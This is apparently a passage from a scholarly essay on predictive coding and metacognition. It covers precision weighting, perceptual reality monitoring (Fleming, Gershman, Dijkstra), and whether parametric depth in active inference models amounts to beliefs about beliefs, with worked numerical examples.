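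- In *Prediction learning in adults with autism and its molecular correlates* (2021), autistic adults learned an association that held 75 per cent of the time and adjusted when it reversed. In an earlier experiment with a 62.5 per cent association they had not adjusted.

*Prediction and Prediction Error in Autism* (2026), a meta-analysis of brain imaging, counted 8 comparisons with stronger responses in autistic people, 13 with weaker responses and 37 with no significant difference. Group sizes and differences between tasks probably explain some of the conflict.

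Two recent studies suggest that the original question was too coarse. Fazioli, Hadad and colleagues (2025), in *Suboptimal but intact integration of Bayesian components during perceptual decision-making in autism*, assessed the contributions of priors and sensory uncertainty separately, which earlier studies had not done. Shi, Allenmark and colleagues had 32 autistic and 32 non-autistic people reproduce time intervals. According to Plank and colleagues, the results suggest that autistic people use their expectations much as others do but revise them more from one trial to the next. This difference shrinks with experience, so short and long experiments could reach different conclusions.

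### Can a free precision explain any result?

Because the results conflict so much, one may suspect that researchers can always find a precision to fit them. Plain predictive coding implies that surprising stimuli produce larger brain responses than expected ones, because they cause larger errors. Some experiments find the reverse. Suppose the expected stimulus causes an error of 1 and the surprising one an error of 4, but the measured responses are 6 and 4. A theorist can fit these responses by multiplying the first error by a precision of 6 and the second by a precision of 1. This works for any two responses, provided neither error is zero.

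Bowman, Collins and colleagues (2023), in *Is predictive coding falsifiable?*, take this objection seriously and reply that precision has other effects besides changing a response's size. In their simulation, precision π changes how readily a unit responds:

responsiveness = τ + (1 − τ)(1 − e^(−π))

Here τ is the unit's basic rate of response. With τ at 0.05, responsiveness is 0.05 when π is 0 and about 0.45 when π is 0.54, the value at which the expected stimulus clearly produced the larger simulated response. A more responsive unit also peaks sooner, and its response contains higher frequencies. Recruiting more neurons would make the response larger but not earlier. So if an expected stimulus produces a larger response that is not earlier, precision is not a good explanation.

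Some of the same researchers had already collected relevant data using degraded speech. When people paid attention, a response at about 250 to 350 milliseconds was larger for expected speech. The researchers found no sign of the predicted change in timing, and the data were two to four times more likely if there was no such change. This is weak evidence against the change, and the experiment was not designed to test timing.

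The prediction also depends on the circuit. In Bogacz's circuit, higher precision weakens an error unit's inhibition of itself, which makes the response larger but slower to reach its final size. With a precision of 4, it takes four times as long as with a precision of 1. Bogacz's circuit therefore predicts a later peak, while the other circuit predicts an earlier one. A response that grew with no change in timing would count against both.

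Theorists use precision to explain attention as well as reliability, which creates a further difficulty. Bowman and colleagues give the example of a driver who watches the pavement out of the corner of her eye, attending to signals she has little reason to trust. If her brain raises their precision, the value overstates their reliability but may be right for avoiding pedestrians. Bowman and colleagues suggest testing whether attention and sensory noise act through one quantity. If they do, attention should help less as the signal gets cleaner. Dosher and Lu found this pattern in 2000, although they explained it with a different model.

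Studies that fit precisions to people's answers cannot use the timing of brain responses in this way. Their estimates are still somewhat constrained, because one value of ν has to fit a person's answers over hundreds of trials. Researchers can also simulate people with known parameters and check whether the fitting procedure recovers them. When Plank and colleagues did this, the true and recovered values of background volatility had a correlation of 0.66, so they shared less than half their variance, even though the simulated people followed the model exactly. With real people, it is also uncertain whether the fitted number corresponds to anything in the brain.

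### Wrong about the world or wrong about one's own signals

According to the argument from misrepresentation, a precision estimate can be too high or too low, so there must be something it is supposed to match, and a state that is supposed to match something represents that thing. Showing that a precision weight is harmful is not enough to support this argument. A radio's volume can be too high, but it can't be false, because it is only a setting. The driver's raised precision and the patients' failure to use the cue about rewards may likewise be cases of a bad setting, not a false representation.

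Lawson's result, if it holds up, is a better case for the argument, because the experimenters set how often the association changed and people can overestimate that rate. But the overestimate would be a mistake about the tones and pictures. Similarly, an estimate of the scatter of rewards in Haarsma's task is about the rewards. Both estimates can be wrong and so have correctness conditions, but those conditions concern the world, which supports the first-order reading. In the experiment by Powers and colleagues, the unreliability could lie in the white noise or in people's hearing, and ν does not separate the two.

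To separate them, we would need someone who was right about external noise and wrong about internal noise. Suppose the noise in a recording and the noise in a listener's hearing each have variance 1. If she hears the recording once, the total variance is 2. If she hears it twice and averages, only the variance from her hearing halves, so the total falls to 1.5. If she instead averages two different recordings of the same sound, both variances halve and the total falls to 1. The table shows these values and what two mistaken listeners would expect.

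| | One hearing | Same recording twice | Two different recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| True variance | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Anna: recording 1, own hearing 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Beth: recording 0, own hearing 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Anna and Beth give a single hearing the same weight, which is too high, so an experiment that played each sound once would give the same ν for both. However, if they could pay for a second hearing, Anna would pay to hear a different recording but not a repeat, while Beth would pay the same for either.

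Anna is right about how noisy the recordings are, so her mistake must be about something in herself. If patients behaved like Anna, that would be evidence that an estimate of internal noise can misrepresent the system's own signals. Patients who behaved like Beth would instead be mistaken about the world. Anna might still be wrong only about her ears, as noisy parts of her body, and not about how accurately she perceives. None of the studies described here gave people this kind of choice.

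The test would be easier to run on an artificial network that separately estimated the noise in its input and in its internal activity, because an engineer could add known amounts of each and then read the network's estimates.

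## Judging that a perception is real, compared with estimating its precision

Someone who hears a tone that nobody played may be giving her hearing too little weight, or she may be mistaking an imagined sound for a real one. To avoid the second mistake, a brain has to judge whether its current activity reflects the world. Some neuroscientists think that a perception becomes conscious only when it passes a check of this kind.

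### Why imagination needs a check

Dijkstra, Fleming and Shea (2026), in *Why do we need imagination–reality monitoring?*, discuss a person who imagines a couch to work out whether it will fit through her front door. To do this, she has to use what her perceptual system has learned about how objects look as they turn. A separate system for imagination would need a complete copy of that knowledge. Copying only the picture of the couch would not help, just as a photograph of a video game doesn't let anyone continue playing it. Brains seem to solve the problem by using the perceptual system for both perception and imagination, and recordings from human neurons support this. But similar activity can then occur whether or not a couch is there, so she has to avoid concluding that the couch she imagines is already in the house.

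Perceptual reality monitoring is the process that distinguishes these cases. The neuroscientist Hakwan Lau gives it a larger role. As Dijkstra and colleagues describe his proposal, circuits in the prefrontal cortex let perceptual activity into experience by determining that it reflects reality and not just noise. The same circuits might also separate reality from imagination, and would then sort activity by whether it reflects the present world, imagination, or noise.

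It is not obvious which cues a mechanism could use to judge whether a perception is real. Imagined scenes usually contain less sensory detail than perceived ones, but some are very detailed. Imagining usually takes deliberate control, but some images come to mind involuntarily, and people also use deliberate control when they attend to something real. Dijkstra and colleagues conclude that the brain probably weighs several cues, none of which is decisive.

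### Gershman's adversarial version

Gershman (2019) begins *The Generative Adversarial Brain* with the example of a person in a bathroom with patterned wallpaper. She seems to see the pattern clearly even at the edge of her vision, where her eyes pick up little detail. She is equally sure that the wallpaper continues behind her head, but she does not seem to see it there. Her belief about the wall behind her could have very high posterior precision and still not feel like seeing, so the feeling that something is real must depend on something other than precision.

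Gershman's explanation borrows a design from machine learning, in which two networks compete. One of them, the generator, works in two directions. Given real sensory data, it proposes a hidden cause, and given a hidden cause, it produces simulated data. The other network, the discriminator, receives a pair consisting of some data and a cause, and outputs the probability that the data were real. Training adjusts the discriminator to make this output accurate and the generator to make it inaccurate. For any pair, the best possible output is

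how common the pair is among real cases / (how common it is among real cases + how common it is among simulated ones)

If a pair turns up three times as often with real data as with simulated data, the output should be 0.75. If the generator's simulations are perfect, the output is 0.5 for every pair.

Gershman suggests that people experience a perception as real when the discriminator accepts it. The brain's simulation of wallpaper at the edge of vision is good enough to be accepted, unlike its simulation of the wall behind the head. He interprets the discriminator as a higher-order representation of perceptual states and places it in the anterior prefrontal cortex, which is active when people decide whether they saw an object or only imagined it.

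Gershman also describes his discussion as "rampantly speculative". One difficulty is that the discriminator gets closer to guessing as the generator improves, so a brain that had learned to simulate the world perfectly could no longer tell its simulations from perception. It would need other evidence, such as how the input changes when the eyes move, which he allows the discriminator to use.

### Fleming's state for "something is there"

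*Awareness as inference in a higher-order state space* (Fleming, 2020) describes a three-level model that needs no competition between networks. The bottom level is the sensory data. The middle level contains perceptual states, one for each possible cause of the data. The top level is a single awareness state with two values, "present" and "absent".

Suppose a screen shows a patch of stripes tilted left, a patch tilted right, or nothing. The data are two numbers, for the strength of the left-tilt and right-tilt signals. Left-tilted stripes produce (2, 0) on average, right-tilted stripes (0, 2) and an empty screen (0, 0), and noise with a standard deviation of 1 disturbs each number. The reading is (2, 0). Relative to the left-tilted stripes, which fit it perfectly, the fit of each possibility is:

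- left: 1
- right: 0.02
- nothing: 0.14

To judge whether something is there, the model averages the likelihood of the evidence over the things that could be there, which gives ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.02 = 0.51. The likelihood if nothing is there is 0.14. If "present" and "absent" were equally likely beforehand, the probability that something is there is 0.51 / (0.51 + 0.14), or about 78 per cent.

The model can give a high probability that something is present while leaving its content uncertain. A reading of (1.5, 1.5) makes it 73 per cent likely that something is there, but doesn't indicate which way the stripes tilt. A reading of (0.8, 0) makes it 71 per cent likely that nothing is there, although left is still five times as likely as right. A person with that reading would say she saw nothing but would often guess the tilt correctly. Patients with blindsight do something similar after damage to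 the visual cortex. Fleming predicts that silencing the neurons behind the awareness state could produce a form of blindsight.

In an earlier model by King and Dehaene, "absent" is one more category alongside "left" and "right". Fleming's model instead puts the categories under "present", which creates an asymmetry because presence can take many forms and absence only one. In the example, nothing had a prior probability of one half and each tilt a quarter. If the data remove all uncertainty, the perceptual level changes by log₂(1/0.25) = 2 bits when the answer is "left" and by log₂(1/0.5) = 1 bit when it is "nothing". With 100 possible objects, the changes would be 7.6 bits and 1 bit. The top level changes by 1 bit in every case.

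Fleming connects this with a finding about briefly flashed words. When people report seeing a word, activity rises steeply across frontal and parietal areas, a response called global ignition. On his account, ignition reflects the larger change in belief at the perceptual level.

However, King and Dehaene's flat arrangement would produce the same 2 bits and 1 bit if it gave "nothing" a prior of one half and each tilt a prior of one quarter. Ignition may therefore depend on the prior probabilities, which makes it weak evidence for a separate awareness state. A brain area that responds equally strongly to presence and absence would be better evidence. Fleming cites an experiment by Merten and Nieder in which monkeys reported whether a faint shape had appeared. Some prefrontal neurons responded when a monkey decided "present", and others responded about as strongly when it decided "absent".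 The monkeys did not know which movement to make until a later cue, so the neurons were not just preparing a movement. The neurons may still have encoded the answer to the experimenters' question rather than a state that exists even when no report is required.

### Presence and precision vary separately

Fleming's simulations mostly keep the noise fixed. Changing it lets us see how presence differs from precision. In this example, one stimulus has mean (2, 0) and its absence has mean (0, 0). The table gives the odds for two readings at two noise levels.

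| Standard deviation of the noise | Precision | Reading (0.1, 0) | Reading (2, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | absent, about 1,300 to 1 | present, about 3,000 to 1 |
| 2 | 0.25 | absent, 1.6 to 1 | present, 1.6 to 1 |

The verdict changes across each row while the precision stays the same, and the precision changes down each of the last two columns while the verdict stays the same. High precision is as useful for establishing absence as for establishing presence. A system that treated high precision as a sign of presence would therefore go wrong when its evidence of absence was strongest.

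Precision can still change the verdict when the prior odds are uneven. If absence is ten times as likely as presence before the reading (2, 0), then after it presence is 300 times as likely as absence at the low noise level, but absence is 6 times as likely as presence at the high one.

Fleming makes a related point with a thought experiment in which a person sitting in a dark room is told there may have been a faint flash. Her visual activity is the same whether her eyes are open or shut, but she can feel which they are, and so knows how much precision to expect. He suggests that the awareness state might therefore need two dimensions, one for whether anything could be seen and one for whether anything is seen. Precision would then be one input to judging whether something is present.

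| Variable | What it ranges over | What the system computes it from | What it controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected precision | Positive numbers, one for a class of errors | The spread of past errors, or context such as fog | How far an error changes a belief |
| Posterior precision | Positive numbers, one for each belief | The precisions of the prior and the data | How much the next reading counts |
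| Presence, in Fleming's model | The probability that something is there | The current reading, its expected noise, and what each possible object would produce | Reports of seeing or not seeing, and predictions sent to lower levels |
| Realness, in Gershman's model | The probability that the data were real | The data together with their proposed cause | What feels real, and how the generator learns |

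### Taking imagined stripes for real ones

Dijkstra, Mazor and colleagues (2021), in *Mistaking imagination for reality*, asked people to detect faint stripes in flickering noise and, in some blocks of trials, to imagine the same stripes while they looked. In the first experiment (96 people), imagining the stripes raised the rate of correct "yes" answers by 6 percentage points and the rate of false alarms by 11. A statistical measure of reluctance to say "yes" fell from 0.26 to −0.06, where zero means no bias. In the second experiment (98 people), the effect was similar whether stripes appeared on 20 or 80 per cent of trials.

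In the third, 36 people sometimes imagined stripes with the opposite tilt, which did not make them less reluctant to say "yes". This suggests the effect depends on what people imagine, not on the effort of doing two things at once. But false alarms rose by about 5 points with either kind of imagery, and only correct detections differed between the two. If people were mistaking mental images for real stripes, we would expect false alarms to depend on the imagined tilt as well. The researchers suggest that some people may have believed the other tilt sometimes appeared.

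A participant who has seen real stripes in an experiment starts to look out for them. To avoid this, Dijkstra and Fleming (2023), in *Subjective signal strength distinguishes reality from imagination*, tested each person only once. People imagined stripes on ten trials while looking at noise, and on the tenth, without warning, faint real stripes gradually appeared. The researchers then asked whether there had been stripes on the screen. They compared three ways in which the strength of the input, X, could combine with the strength of imagery, V:

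- Separate signals: the judgement depends on X alone.
- Suppression: it depends on X − V, because the brain explains the input away as imagination.
- Mixing: it depends on X + V.

In each case people judge the stripes real if the result exceeds a threshold, which the researchers set at 2.5. If X is 1 and V is 1.8, the results are 1, −0.8 and 2.8, so only mixing gives the answer "real". Mixing also implies that very vivid imagery can exceed the threshold with no input.

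In the main experiment, which had 272 participants, 41 per cent judged the stripes real when they matched the imagined ones, and 25 per cent did so when they did not match. Among those whose imagery matched, people who answered "real" had rated their imagery as more vivid than the others had, at 3.1 against 2.2 on a five-point scale. In a second experiment, 339 people saw only noise, and the few who reported stripes had again rated their imagery as more vivid than the rest, at 2.8 against 2.3. Both vividness results fit the mixing model and contradict the other two.

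The gap between 41 and 25 per cent is less certain, because the researchers excluded 36 people who reported the wrong tilt. In the group whose imagery did not match, these would include anyone who mistook the imagined stripes for real ones, and counting them would have raised the 25 per cent figure.

Scientific American's *How the Brain Tells Imagination from Reality* describes a 2025 brain-imaging study that Dijkstra led. People looked for faint diagonal stripes, which were present on half the trials, while imagining the same pattern or its opposite. Activity in the fusiform gyrus, a region near the temples, predicted whether they thought the pattern was real, even when they had only imagined it. This activity seemed to reflect the sum of imagery and perception, which the anterior insula appeared to turn into a yes-or-no decision. Nakamura and Lau (2025), in *Perceptual metacognition beyond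 confidence*, describe these results in terms of higher brain regions monitoring signals in the fusiform gyrus. The scans cannot show that the fusiform activity causes the judgement, and Dijkstra planned to test this by stimulating the region.

People do not seem to notice that imagining stripes makes them more likely to report seeing them. If they did, they should trust a "yes" less while imagining. Dijkstra, Mazor and Fleming (2024), in *Confidence ratings do not distinguish imagination from reality*, tested this in 102 people and then in another 111. Imagery again made people readier to say "yes", and in both experiments the level of evidence at which they felt confident shifted by about as much as the level at which they said "yes". In the second experiment, people were slightly more confident in a "yes" when imagining the stripes they were trying to detect.

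When asked at the end, the second group correctly said that imagining the same stripes had made them more likely to report stripes, with an average answer of 68 on a scale where 50 meant no effect. But the people who believed the effect was larger had not shown a larger one. People's confidence on each trial probably comes from the same mixed signal as the answer itself, while their later opinion probably comes from general knowledge about imagination.

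### Is the judgement about the world or about the perception?

One could argue that reality monitoring is metarepresentational but precision weighting is not. Precision weighting only changes how much a signal counts, whereas a reality judgement sorts perceptions into those that reflect the world and those that don't, which seems to require representing them as perceptions. Fleming describes awareness reports as metacognitive decisions about a model of perceptual content.

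On a simpler reading of the calculation in his model, the top state gives the probability that one of the possible objects is there. "Something is there" is more abstract than "left-tilted stripes are there", as "fruit" is more abstract than "apple", but both are about the world. We can distinguish this reading from two others by varying the example of the couch.

| Situation | "Something is there" | "This activity came from my eyes" | "Things are as this perception represents them" |
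|---|---|---|---|
| She sees the couch in the hall | true | true | true |
| She imagines it in an empty hall | false | false | false |
| She imagines it there, and it arrived an hour ago | true | false | true |
| She sees an armchair and takes it for the couch | true | true | false |

The first content is first-order. The second is about an internal state, but only about where that state came from, so it fails Shea's test for metarepresentation. Only the third passes, because its truth depends on what the perception represents.

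To choose between them, we can again ask which one explains the system's success. If the judgement decides whether to run from a tiger, all that matters is whether a tiger is there. The experiments with stripes also fit the reading that the judgement is about what is there, because "yes" was the correct answer whenever stripes were on the screen, even if imagery had supplied most of the signal.

The second content matters if the judgement also controls memory. Someone who imagines the couch in her hall just after it has arrived would be right that it is there. But if her brain stored the scene as something she had seen, it would also store invented details. The third content would matter only if the system used the judgement to reject "couch" while keeping "something is there". Fleming's top state does not do this, since it would stay high in the armchair case.

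The person in the dark room gives the best reason to look for more than first-order content. With her eyes shut, she can be almost certain that she did not see a flash, while having little idea whether there was one. The simple version of the model represents only the probability of a flash. The two-dimensional version could also represent that nothing could be seen, and so support the report "I didn't see anything". But it is a fact about her body that her eyes are shut, and states that represent the body can be first-order too. So the presence state is ambiguous in much the same way as a precision estimate, and calling it higher-order because it is at a higher level does not settle what it represents.

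### What a predictive coding network would need

The animal in Bogacz's tutorial judges the size of food from reflected light, but it cannot conclude that there is no food. With the same expectation and variances as before, its network settles on a size of exactly 1 when the light intensity is 0. The deep networks of Baskakovs and colleagues have a precision for every unit, but they would likewise classify a blank picture as some kind of clothing.

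To represent absence, the animal's network would need a state for "no food", with its own prediction about the light. It would also have to compare that prediction with the combined predictions for all possible food sizes. Summed over all sizes, the probability of getting no light is about 30 times lower if there is food than if there is none. A network that keeps only its best guess does not have this sum, so it would need to store a range of guesses or approximate it.

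It would also need an expected precision that follows the actual noise. With precision fixed at 1, as in most existing networks, the reading (0.1, 0) favours absence by 6 to 1 in all conditions, whereas the correct odds in the example above were 1,300 to 1 or 1.6 to 1, depending on the noise.

The comparison can be made without Bayesian inference. *Modelling the simultaneous encoding/serial experience theory of the perceptual moment* describes a network with an added level that extracts a single visibility signal from the layers below. The network has no generative model, so its visibility signal, unlike Fleming's awareness state, does not predict what those layers should contain.

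The memory network for handwritten digits would need a further addition to tell perception from imagination. It replays stored images with its input errors switched off. A state that recorded whether these errors were on or off would separate replay from perception without relying on signal strength, which people seem to rely on. If the network then learned only from images that arrived while the errors were on, it would be using the state to treat activity differently depending on its source. The state would still carry no information about whether the network had recognised the digit correctly.

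## Beliefs about beliefs in layered active inference models

The state that would let the digit network distinguish replay from perception records a setting of the network: whether its input errors are given weight. Some models also include a level that infers how much weight the level below should give its input. Most of these models come from active inference, the theory that perception and action both serve to reduce current or expected future free energy. Their designers often describe the extra level as holding beliefs about the system's own beliefs.

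A model with such a level has parametric depth. In an ordinary hierarchy, a higher state predicts what a lower state will be, as when the guess "man" predicts shoulders. With parametric depth, a higher state stands for a parameter of the lower level, usually a precision. For example, in the hierarchical Gaussian filter's volatility coupling, the higher state sets the variance of the river's daily step. Sandved-Smith, Bogotá and Hohwy define parametric depth as a model's ability to form beliefs about the parameters of its own modelling process. Their wording suggests the metarepresentational reading, but the calculation doesn't settle whether that reading is right.

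### How a higher level sharpens a lower one

A woman on a pier watches a harbour light that is either red or green. When it is red, it looks red to her with probability 0.8 and green with probability 0.2. These two numbers are a likelihood, which gives the probability of each appearance for a given true colour. A precision γ changes the likelihood by raising each number to the power γ and rescaling the results so that they add up to 1:

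new probability = p^γ / (sum of p^γ over all appearances)

At a precision of 2, the numbers become 0.64 and 0.04, which rescale to 0.94 and 0.06. At a precision of 0.5, they become 0.89 and 0.45, which rescale to 0.67 and 0.33. If she had no idea of the colour beforehand and the light looks red, then at a precision of 2 she should be 94 per cent sure that it is red, and at 0.5 she should be 67 per cent sure. At a precision of 0, both numbers rescale to 0.5 and she learns nothing about the colour from how the light looks.

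Here γ is an exponent rather than an inverse variance, but it also controls precision. Raising a bell curve with variance v to the power γ and rescaling it gives a bell curve with variance v/γ, so doubling γ doubles the precision.

The higher level can also infer γ from the observations. Suppose the woman knows from a timetable that the light is red, but not whether the night is clear (a precision of 2) or foggy (0.5). Each time the light looks red, the odds of a clear night rise by a factor of 0.94/0.67, or 1.4. Five such looks raise them by a factor of 5.6, but one look in which the light seems green lowers them by a factor of about 5.7, which cancels all five. The inferred precision then determines how much weight her next look gets.

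### Confidence in a plan, read as emotion

In the model from *Deeply Felt Affect* (Hesp, Smith and colleagues, 2021), the higher level infers the precision of the agent's plans. The simulated agent moves through a T-maze, a corridor that ends in a choice between a left and a right arm. It learns which arm is good, and then the researchers swap the arms.

The lower level gives each plan a score, the expected free energy, which is roughly how badly the plan is likely to turn out given what the agent wants and what it still does not know. Each plan's probability is proportional to exp(−γ × score). If two plans score 1 and 3, the better one has a probability of 88 per cent when γ is 1, 98 per cent when γ is 2 and 73 per cent when γ is 0.5. So γ measures how far the agent trusts its scores. Hesp and colleagues call it the precision of the action model.

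The agent revises γ when new observations change the probabilities of its plans. The revision depends on a quantity that the researchers call affective charge:

affective charge = sum over plans of (probability before − probability after) × score

The inverse of γ falls by this amount. Suppose γ is 1 and the scores are again 1 and 3. If the observations raise the probability of the better plan from 88 to 95 per cent, the charge is +0.14 and γ rises to 1.16. If they lower it to 73 per cent, the charge is −0.30 and γ falls to 0.77. If the scores stay the same, the agent would start its next choice with a probability of 91 per cent for the better plan in the first case and 82 per cent in the second.

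The higher level has a state with two values, which the researchers interpret as positive and negative valence, the pleasant or unpleasant side of an emotion. Each value predicts a different γ, and the affective charge is evidence about which value is correct. This state carries over between trials, so an agent in the negative state begins the next trial less committed to its plans. When the arms change places, the plan the agent trusted fails, the charge turns negative and the agent's confidence drops. Its confidence can recover as it learns the new arrangement.

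The swap makes this precision a better candidate for metarepresentation than a sensory precision. The maze is as predictable after the swap as before, because only the location of the good arm has changed. A state with the content "this maze is unpredictable" would therefore be false. But the agent's scores are unreliable until it relearns them, and trusting them less helps because the agent then tries the other arm more often. Shea's argument about dopamine relied on a case like this, in which only the content that mentions another representation explains the success. γ makes choices more or less random, but it also seems to describe something, because the agent estimates it from evidence and the estimate can be wrong about how well the scores predict results.

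The word "valence" needs separate support, because the maze agent's equations would be the same if the researchers had called its two valence values "bold" and "cautious". Joffily and Coricelli (2013), in *Emotional Valence and the Free-Energy Principle*, had already used the word for another quantity, the rate at which free energy falls. By their definition, valence is negative when sensations increasingly violate expectations, and one of its functions is to make the agent learn faster. While the maze agent is working out that the arms have changed places, its free energy may be falling while its confidence in its plans is still low. Valence would then be positive by Joffily and Coricelli's definition and negative by that of Hesp and colleagues. *Metacognitive Feelings* adds a further family of theories, in which emotion comes from predicting and regulating the state of the body, and treats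 it as compatible with accounts based on changes in prediction error. The theories may well be compatible, but then "valence" is a hypothesis about how a quantity relates to people's feelings.

Deane (2021), in *Consciousness in active inference*, bases a theory of consciousness on the precision of the action model. On his account, a system is conscious because it infers, over several levels and timescales, how well its actions will bring about the outcomes that keep it going. The theory is partly a reply to critics who say that predictive processing cannot determine which systems other than awake humans are conscious. But the maze agent already makes a simple version of this inference, and few people would call it conscious, so the theory needs a clear account of how many levels and timescales are enough.

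### Attention, and awareness of attention

*Towards a computational phenomenology of mental action* (Sandved-Smith, Hesp and colleagues, 2021) added a third level to model mind-wandering. The simulated agent has to keep its attention on an object it perceives.

1. The first level represents the object.
2. The second represents whether the agent is focused or distracted, and this sets the precision of the first level's likelihood. The agent can also choose between attentional states, which the researchers treat as a mental action.
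3. The third represents how aware the agent is of its attention. It sets the precision of the second level's likelihood, which connects the evidence about attention with the attentional states.

The agent repeatedly drifts into distraction, infers that it has drifted, and returns to the object. The third level affects how soon it notices. Suppose the agent thinks it has a 20 per cent chance of being distracted, and a signal is four times as likely when it is distracted as when it is focused (0.8 against 0.2). If awareness is high, with a precision of 2, these likelihoods sharpen to 0.94 and 0.06, and one signal raises the probability of distraction to 80 per cent. If awareness is low, with a precision of 0.5, one signal raises it only to 33 per cent, and the agent would need three signals to think distraction more likely than not.

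Thomas Metzinger doubted that a theory of this kind could cover mental action at all. He points out in *The Problem of Mental Action* that a mental action has no motor output to control and no sensory input for bodily movement to change. The three-level model avoids this problem by treating one level as the environment of another. The second level gets its evidence from the first level and acts by changing the first level's precision.

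Sandved-Smith and colleagues define meta-awareness as a third-order state about second-order attentional states, and they do not require the agent to reflect on itself in propositions. We can use the harbour example to test whether the model supports this description. Suppose the first level represents the colour of the light, the second represents whether the air is clear or foggy, with precisions of 2 and 0.5 as before, and the third represents whether the woman's fog gauge is working well or badly. She can act on the second level by walking to the end of the pier, where there is less fog. The numbers are the same as in the previous example, so one gauge signal again raises the probability of fog from 20 to 80 per cent, or to 33 per cent if the gauge is working badly, but all three levels now represent things in the harbour.

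Whether the second level represents attention therefore depends on what its state responds to and controls in the system, not on the structure alone. If the state tracks and changes the gain that the system applies to its own signals, as attention does, there is good reason to say it represents that gain. A simulation without fog cannot test whether the agent could tell fog from distraction. A better model would include both, along with evidence that separates them. For example, if a second observer on the pier sees the light clearly, the first observer's trouble is probably not the fog.

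The same difficulty affects a related proposal. Philosophers call an experience transparent when a person seems to be in direct contact with a thing, and opaque when she notices that she is having an experience of it. Limanowski and Friston (2018), in *‘Seeing the Dark’*, connect opacity with expected precision, and suggest that introspective attention works by directing precision at perceptual evidence. This may be part of how people notice their own experiences. But when the woman on the pier notices the fog, she also lowers the expected precision of what she sees, even though she has noticed the weather rather than her own experience.

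*Modeling autonomous shifts between focus state and mind-wandering* describes a much simpler, artificial network that switches between similar states. The network is recurrent, so its activity at one moment feeds into the next. It learned to generate four repeating patterns, with random transitions between them, and then received one of the patterns as input. A number called the meta-prior sets how close the network's interpretation of its input must stay to its expectations. When the meta-prior is low, the network follows the input closely, which the paper compares to focused attention. When it is high, the expectations dominate, which the paper compares to mind-wandering.

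The network changes its meta-prior according to its recent average error. When the error comes close to a lower threshold, the meta-prior is likely to jump to its high value, and when it comes close to an upper threshold, to its low value. A driver on an easy road may similarly start to daydream and return to the task when the car drifts. The meta-prior responds to errors rather than following a schedule written by hand, but the network has no probability distribution over the meta-prior's possible values and no state that predicts it. The rule controls how much the network relies on its expectations without giving it a belief about that reliance. This implementation therefore shows that an artificial system can cycle between focus and wandering without beliefs about beliefs.

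### When a parameter counts as a belief

In a short commentary, *Towards a Bayesian mechanics of metacognitive particles*, Da Costa and Sandved-Smith (2024) proposed a more general definition of metacognition, meant to apply to any physical system. They developed it in *Metacognitive particles, mental action and the sense of agency* (Sandved-Smith and Da Costa, 2024). A "particle" here is anything, from a molecule to a person, with a boundary that separates its inside from its surroundings. The boundary is a Markov blanket, so the inside and the outside affect each other only through it. Once we know what has happened at the boundary, learning about the inside tells us nothing more about the outside.

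A particle is cognitive if we can assign to each of its internal states a probability distribution over external states, so that the most likely internal state, given the boundary, encodes the correct posterior. It is metacognitive if some of its internal states encode beliefs about other internal states in the same sense. In the fullest case, which Sandved-Smith and Da Costa call active metacognition, the particle contains another particle with its own boundary. The inner particle holds beliefs about all the parameters of the outer one's beliefs and can change those parameters through its boundary. In passive metacognition, the higher states have no boundary of their own and hold beliefs about only some of the parameters. Sandved-Smith and Da Costa write that these higher states cannot directly influence the lower ones, but the equations in their example allow it.

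These definitions are broad. In a house with a cellar, the hall temperature follows the weather as far as the outer walls allow, so we can assign to each hall temperature a best estimate of the outdoor temperature. Likewise, we can assign to each cellar temperature an estimate of the hall temperature. If the cellar also warms or cools the hall, the house comes close to being an actively metacognitive particle. Sandved-Smith and Da Costa acknowledge that the exact conditions a system's dynamics must meet are still open, and stricter conditions might exclude the house. But they would need to do so for a reason connected with metacognition, and the definition does not supply one.

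Sandved-Smith and Da Costa anticipate the objection that a belief about a parameter is not a belief about a belief. They answer that a Bayesian belief is a probability distribution and that its parameters describe it completely, so a distribution over the parameters amounts to a belief about the belief. Suppose an engineer estimates the river level at 13.2, with a variance of 0.8, and writes both numbers on a slip of paper. A clerk who has glimpsed the slip is fairly sure what the numbers are. Given how the engineer uses them, they do describe her belief completely. But if the clerk doesn't know that they concern a river, he has no opinion about what she believes or whether she is right. To have one, he would need to connect the numbers with the river. In the definition of a particle, the theorist makes this connection by assigning distributions to internal states, and the higher-level state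 need not represent the assignment.

The inner particle's full belief covers the world as well as the lower-level states. In the formula that Sandved-Smith and Da Costa give, it is the product of the inner particle's distribution over possible lower-level beliefs and the distribution over the world that each of those beliefs contains. If the lower-level belief is centred on 13.2, the inner particle therefore also expects a river level of about 13.2. It has no independent expectation about the river that could conflict with this, so it cannot represent the lower-level belief as mistaken. The precision in the maze model does better in this respect, because it falls when the agent's scores and the results diverge.

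The higher state may cover a parameter of the generative model or a parameter of the posterior. The fogginess of the harbour is a parameter of the woman's generative model, which describes how the light produces its appearance. A higher state that ranges over its values treats it as another hidden cause in the world, like the volatility of the river. The width of her current belief about the light is a parameter of her posterior, which is a state of hers. Discussions of parametric depth often switch between the two kinds of parameter. Deane, for example, describes precision as the extent to which a system takes observations to map reliably to hidden states, which fits the fog, but in the same passage treats attention as a matter of beliefs about the system's beliefs. In metacognitive particles, the higher state covers a parameter of the posterior, so they are closer to metarepresentation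 than a model that only infers how noisy its input is, but they still lack the connection that the clerk needed.

### A longer chain or a loop

The definition extends to any number of levels. Da Costa and Sandved-Smith describe a chain in which the highest states hold beliefs about beliefs about beliefs, and so on down to the world. In a chain of three, the first level holds beliefs about the world, the second about the first, and the third about the second. However many levels we add, no level holds beliefs about the highest one.

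Sandved-Smith and Da Costa expect the number of levels to be finite. Each extra level makes the model more complex, and a system that minimises free energy should keep a level only if it improves predictions enough to justify the added complexity. They therefore expect the innermost states, which they call the cognitive core, to hold beliefs, though no level holds beliefs about them. They conjecture that this is a basic limit on self-representation. They also think the core's information about every level beneath it might explain why experience seems unified.

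A chain of this kind does not fit a same-order theory such as Kriegel's, because no state in it represents itself. It might fit a higher-order theory, provided that each level represents the one below as a representation. The innermost state would then be an unconscious thought that makes another state conscious, which critics of higher-order theories find puzzling.

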